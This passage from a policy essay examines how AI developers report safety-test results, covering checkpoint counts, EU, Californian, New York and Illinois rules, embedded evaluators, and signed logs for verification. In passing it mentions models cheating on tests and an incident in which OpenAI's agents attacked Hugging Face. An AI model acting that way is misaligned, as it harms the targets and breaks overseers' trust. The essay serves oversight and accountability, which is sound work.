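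The tier can depend on the result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but might withhold the name if the test revealed a serious weakness it hadn't yet fixed. After fixing the weakness, or after a set period such as a year, it could share more.

The two schemes differ most over elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want a detailed public account, except for sensitive parts. The Forum keeps the details in the second tier, although it admits that many experts would publish them. It suggests that developers could at least disclose the hours they spent. Attestations are a reasonable compromise if developers use them only for the parts that are actually dangerous.

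None of this is a good reason to withhold the number of checkpoints, since that number doesn't reveal how to make a pathogen or get past a filter. It would fit in the Forum's first tier, next to the models tested, and the aggregation rule would belong with the method of calculation.

Protecting trade secrets is a reason to leave out the checkpoints' dates. A developer that also objects to giving the total number of checkpoints tested could publish a range. On the lab-protocol test, a range of "between five and ten" would leave only about a point of uncertainty about how much luck affected the score.

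Developers may benefit from publishing how many checkpoints they tested. The Forum notes that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less dangerous information to reveal. Ten checkpoints that all fall below a threshold support such a claim better than one, so a developer that tested ten makes its case look weaker by leaving the number out.

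The last worry is that developers will treat reporting standards as a box-ticking exercise. ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or hold back better methods. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent box-ticking by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer built its test in general. They concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has skipped a criterion that applies only in some cases.

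Developers could abuse a checkpoint count in the same way. A developer could try ten checkpoints on half of the questions, run only the best one on the full test, and truthfully report that it ran one checkpoint on the full test. To prevent this, the count should include every checkpoint tested on any of the questions, with runs that failed because of a broken harness listed separately. Even then, readers would have to trust the number unless someone outside the company could compare it with the test logs.

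## Who can require these disclosures, and who can check them?

Reporting standards are voluntary, but a government can require developers to tell the public or a regulator how many checkpoints they tested. By the end of 2026, the EU and three American states had adopted rules on reporting safety test results. The EU's rules come fairly close to covering checkpoints, while the state laws are much less specific.

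### The EU's code

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the code. The chapter's lead drafters expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, for example by demanding information or access to a model.

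Signatory companies promise to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's most serious risks. It must also explain how the company ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across model versions and settings. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

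"All results" seems to cover a high score on a weapons test even if the company later abandoned the checkpoint. But the code's glossary defines "model" with three examples of versions that count: the most advanced ones, the same ones without safeguards, and those in wide use, so a company could argue that an early checkpoint is none of these. The measures on Model Reports don't require companies to report the number of checkpoints or runs. They also don't mention rules for combining scores, though a full account of how a company scored a test should include them. The glossary lists repeated runs and statistical power only as examples of how a company might show that its tests are rigorous.

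The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are enough to show a regulator what the test looks like, but not to find rare behaviour. If a model cheats on 1% of attempts, five samples have about a 5% chance of including an example of cheating, while 300 samples have a 95% chance. Each company must also keep a detailed description of its tests for at least ten years, and the AI Office can ask for this description and for more samples. The Office could therefore probably find out, without any change to the code, how many checkpoints a company tested.

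The public gets much less information. A company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary can describe the results in general terms.

### California, New York and Illinois

California took the opposite approach by requiring developers to report to the public, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. Its law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when they release a model, these developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). They can meet this requirement by including the summaries in a system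 card.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to identify the version it tested, give the number of runs or explain how it combined scores. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, but that rule concerns the released version, which may differ from the one tested. The law encourages developers to match industry best practice.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may prove more useful. Suppose a developer scores ten checkpoints on a weapons test and publishes the lowest score as "the model's result". A court might well find this misleading, although the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. But nobody outside the company would know about the other nine scores. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly warns that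 without outside verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

The law also lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that a developer has removed something, but nothing marks the absence of a checkpoint count that the developer never had to include.

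New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, says that New York and California require identical transparency reports, so New York's law omits the same details. But the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also creates an office that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. That office could ask for checkpoint counts without a new law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and $3 million for later violations.

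Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), developers must publish the same kind of summaries as in California, but in a machine-readable format that makes their claims easier to verify. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. California's legislature had considered requiring annual audits, starting in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow. Neither California nor New York kept an audit requirement in its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

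An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer met the law's requirements for its safety framework, including whether it followed that framework. If the developer promised in its framework to test every checkpoint and count the highest score, the auditor can check that it did. If the developer promised only "appropriate" tests, it could leave out nine checkpoints and still pass. The state also receives only the redacted audit report, whereas the EU's AI Office receives an almost complete Model Report.

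| | Who receives the results | When it applies | Versions tested | Number of runs | How scores were combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, but no checkpoint count | Not required | Only how the tests were scored |
| California | The public | Since January 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
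| New York | The public | From January 2027 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Illinois | The public, plus a redacted audit report for the public and the state | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Not among the duties Morrison Foerster lists | Not listed | Not listed |

All three states also require large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries may include information about unreleased models, but they are confidential, so the public won't see them.

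### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. NPR mentions no promise to publish test results or to disclose model versions, runs or methods of combining scores. A company might well satisfy the accord by having an auditor review its procedures without seeing any scores.

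The accord is also unlikely to replace the audits in Illinois, because it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. A developer there can rely on federal rules instead of the state's only if those rules impose substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes this as the first partnership of its kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was interested in a similar arrangement, and in November OpenAI signed the four assessors who will see its checkpoints and other internal material. By December 2026, both companies had begun to act on their pledges. How much these evaluators can confirm will depend on which records they see and what they may publish.

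### What an outsider can check

| What the evaluator has | What it can check | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The published card | Whether the figures are consistent with each other | That the developer misreported or left out results |
| The released model | Whether that model gets a similar score again | That unreleased versions scored differently |
| Earlier checkpoints | How those versions score, and the trend between them | That the developer held other checkpoints back |
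| The full log of tests | How many checkpoints and runs there were, in what order, and how they produced the published score | That the developer ran tests without logging them |

Access to the released model is of limited use for detecting selection. Suppose a system card reports a single run of the lab-protocol test, with a score of 66, and an evaluator who runs the test five times gets a mean of 62. The 4-point gap has a standard error of about 3.3, so it could easily be chance. More runs by the evaluator would barely help, because the developer's single score would still have a standard deviation of 3 points.

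Comparing scores across several tests reveals more. If the developer reported the highest of ten equally good checkpoints on each of ten similar, independent tests, its scores would exceed the evaluator's by 4.6 points on average. Without selection, the average gap would be close to zero, with a standard error of about 1 point. An evaluator with only the released model could therefore tell that something was wrong, but not whether the developer had selected the highest scores, used a better harness or tested a different model.

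Earlier checkpoints help with that last question, and evaluators who sign up under the EU code should get some of them. Developers that sign the code promise to give evaluators adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards and the results of past tests. But an evaluator who receives three checkpoints can't tell whether the developer tested only those three or many more.

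An auditor needs the full log to confirm that the developer left no checkpoint out, and the log itself must be complete. The auditor could test this by comparing the log with records that the developer keeps for other reasons. For example, the EU code calls for developers to keep a registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, to help prevent theft. Every checkpoint an auditor finds there should either appear in the test log or be one that the developer says it never tested. To detect a checkpoint that the developer tested and then deleted, the auditor would also need records of how the developer used its computers.

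### Fingerprints, signed logs and registered plans

Cryptography can make some of these checks easier. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint. Changing even one weight in a model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer could publish the fingerprint of each tested checkpoint in its system card without revealing anything useful about the weights, and an auditor with access to the company's servers could confirm that the released model has the same fingerprint.

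This would show which weights the developer tested, but not how it ran them. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 would have the same fingerprint despite their different filters, so a developer would need to fingerprint the filters and harness too. Developers sometimes round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint but may hardly affect behaviour. Ordinary customers can't calculate a fingerprint because they can only send requests to the developer's servers.

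A signed log applies the same idea to a sequence of tests. After each run, the developer records the score, the time and the checkpoint's fingerprint, adds the fingerprint of the previous entry, and signs the new entry with a digital key. If someone later deletes the seventh run, the eighth entry will no longer match the one before it. The developer could still rewrite everything from the seventh run onwards and sign it again. To guard against this, it could send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every week. The fingerprint would be only a few dozen characters long and would reveal no scores. But a signed log can't reveal a test that the developer ran and never logged.

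A developer can also register its test plan before it sees any results. If the plan contains sensitive details, the developer can register only a digital fingerprint of it and reveal the plan later, so that anyone can check that the two match. The developer could cheat by registering one plan to report the mean and another to report the maximum, then revealing whichever looks better. Whoever keeps the register should therefore publish the number of plans registered for each model.

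Websites that host downloadable models already list fingerprints of the files, so users can check that their copies are intact. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, using fingerprints and signed logs to verify system cards is still a proposal. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed another way to check safety claims in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (August 2026). AI developers have so far taken weaker steps than registering a plan. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for its virus-protocol trial and later lowered it.

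These tools can show that a record is authentic, but not that the test was good or that the developer drew the right conclusion from it.

### Is access enough?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that embedded evaluators' results are useful, and its title sums up one worry about them. An evaluator could spend six months inside a company, read every test log and publish one sentence saying that the risk is acceptable. Readers would have to trust the evaluator as well as the developer. This would be an improvement if the evaluator were competent and independent, but readers still could not check the conclusion.

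Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worked on METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face, but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure this risk. She says companies and outside investigators need to produce far more concrete evidence, and publish as much of it as they can, before anyone audits such claims.

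Cotra gives three reasons for publishing it. Companies can learn from each other's methods, which are hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress, can help set standards. The public can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's report on the incident described its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code.

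Cotra is right about broad claims of safety, because an auditor can't do much with the statement that a risk is "very low". But "we tested ten checkpoints, and the highest score was 66" is precise enough to verify today, even if nobody agrees on what 66 means for safety. Auditors could therefore begin with counts, versions and calculations while scientists work on better measures of risk. However, readers might mistake an audit of the records for an endorsement of the model.

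Auditors still need to check the log of evaluation runs even when a developer publishes its evidence. If the developer published ten scores and hid an eleventh, outside scientists could analyse the ten carefully without learning about the eleventh.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in?

Evaluators themselves supply much of the evidence that they depend on developers. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra over five business days before its release and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days. It disclosed this under the AEF-1 standard, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The EU code describes 20 as appropriate for most risks and methods. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

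Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames this on the companies having "all the bargaining power". An evaluator that complains too loudly may not be invited back. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR says no such laws exist. Illinois will soon require audits of compliance with its rules on safety frameworks, but an auditor may not have to test the model.

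METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It takes no other payment from them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. These are conflicts of interest, but METR's disclosure lets readers take them into account. The announcements of Accenture's work inside Anthropic didn't mention a possible conflict, although Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

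The laws define independence more strictly than the companies' pledges appear to. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, so Accenture's other business with Anthropic might disqualify it from the yearly audit, depending on how the state interprets the rule. The EU code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. If regulators counted the need for access to unreleased models as operational dependence, hardly any experienced evaluators would qualify.

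Replacements would be hard to find. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, says that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies at some point in their careers. A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the people best able to spot a missing checkpoint. It seems better to require disclosure of personal ties and ban financial ones.

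Public bodies can avoid the financial conflicts, but they still need access. The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce and has sometimes had only a few days with a model. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the Commission can legally demand access to a model, but the office may not have enough staff to use that power fully. When the EU published its code in 2025, the safety chapter's drafters called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.
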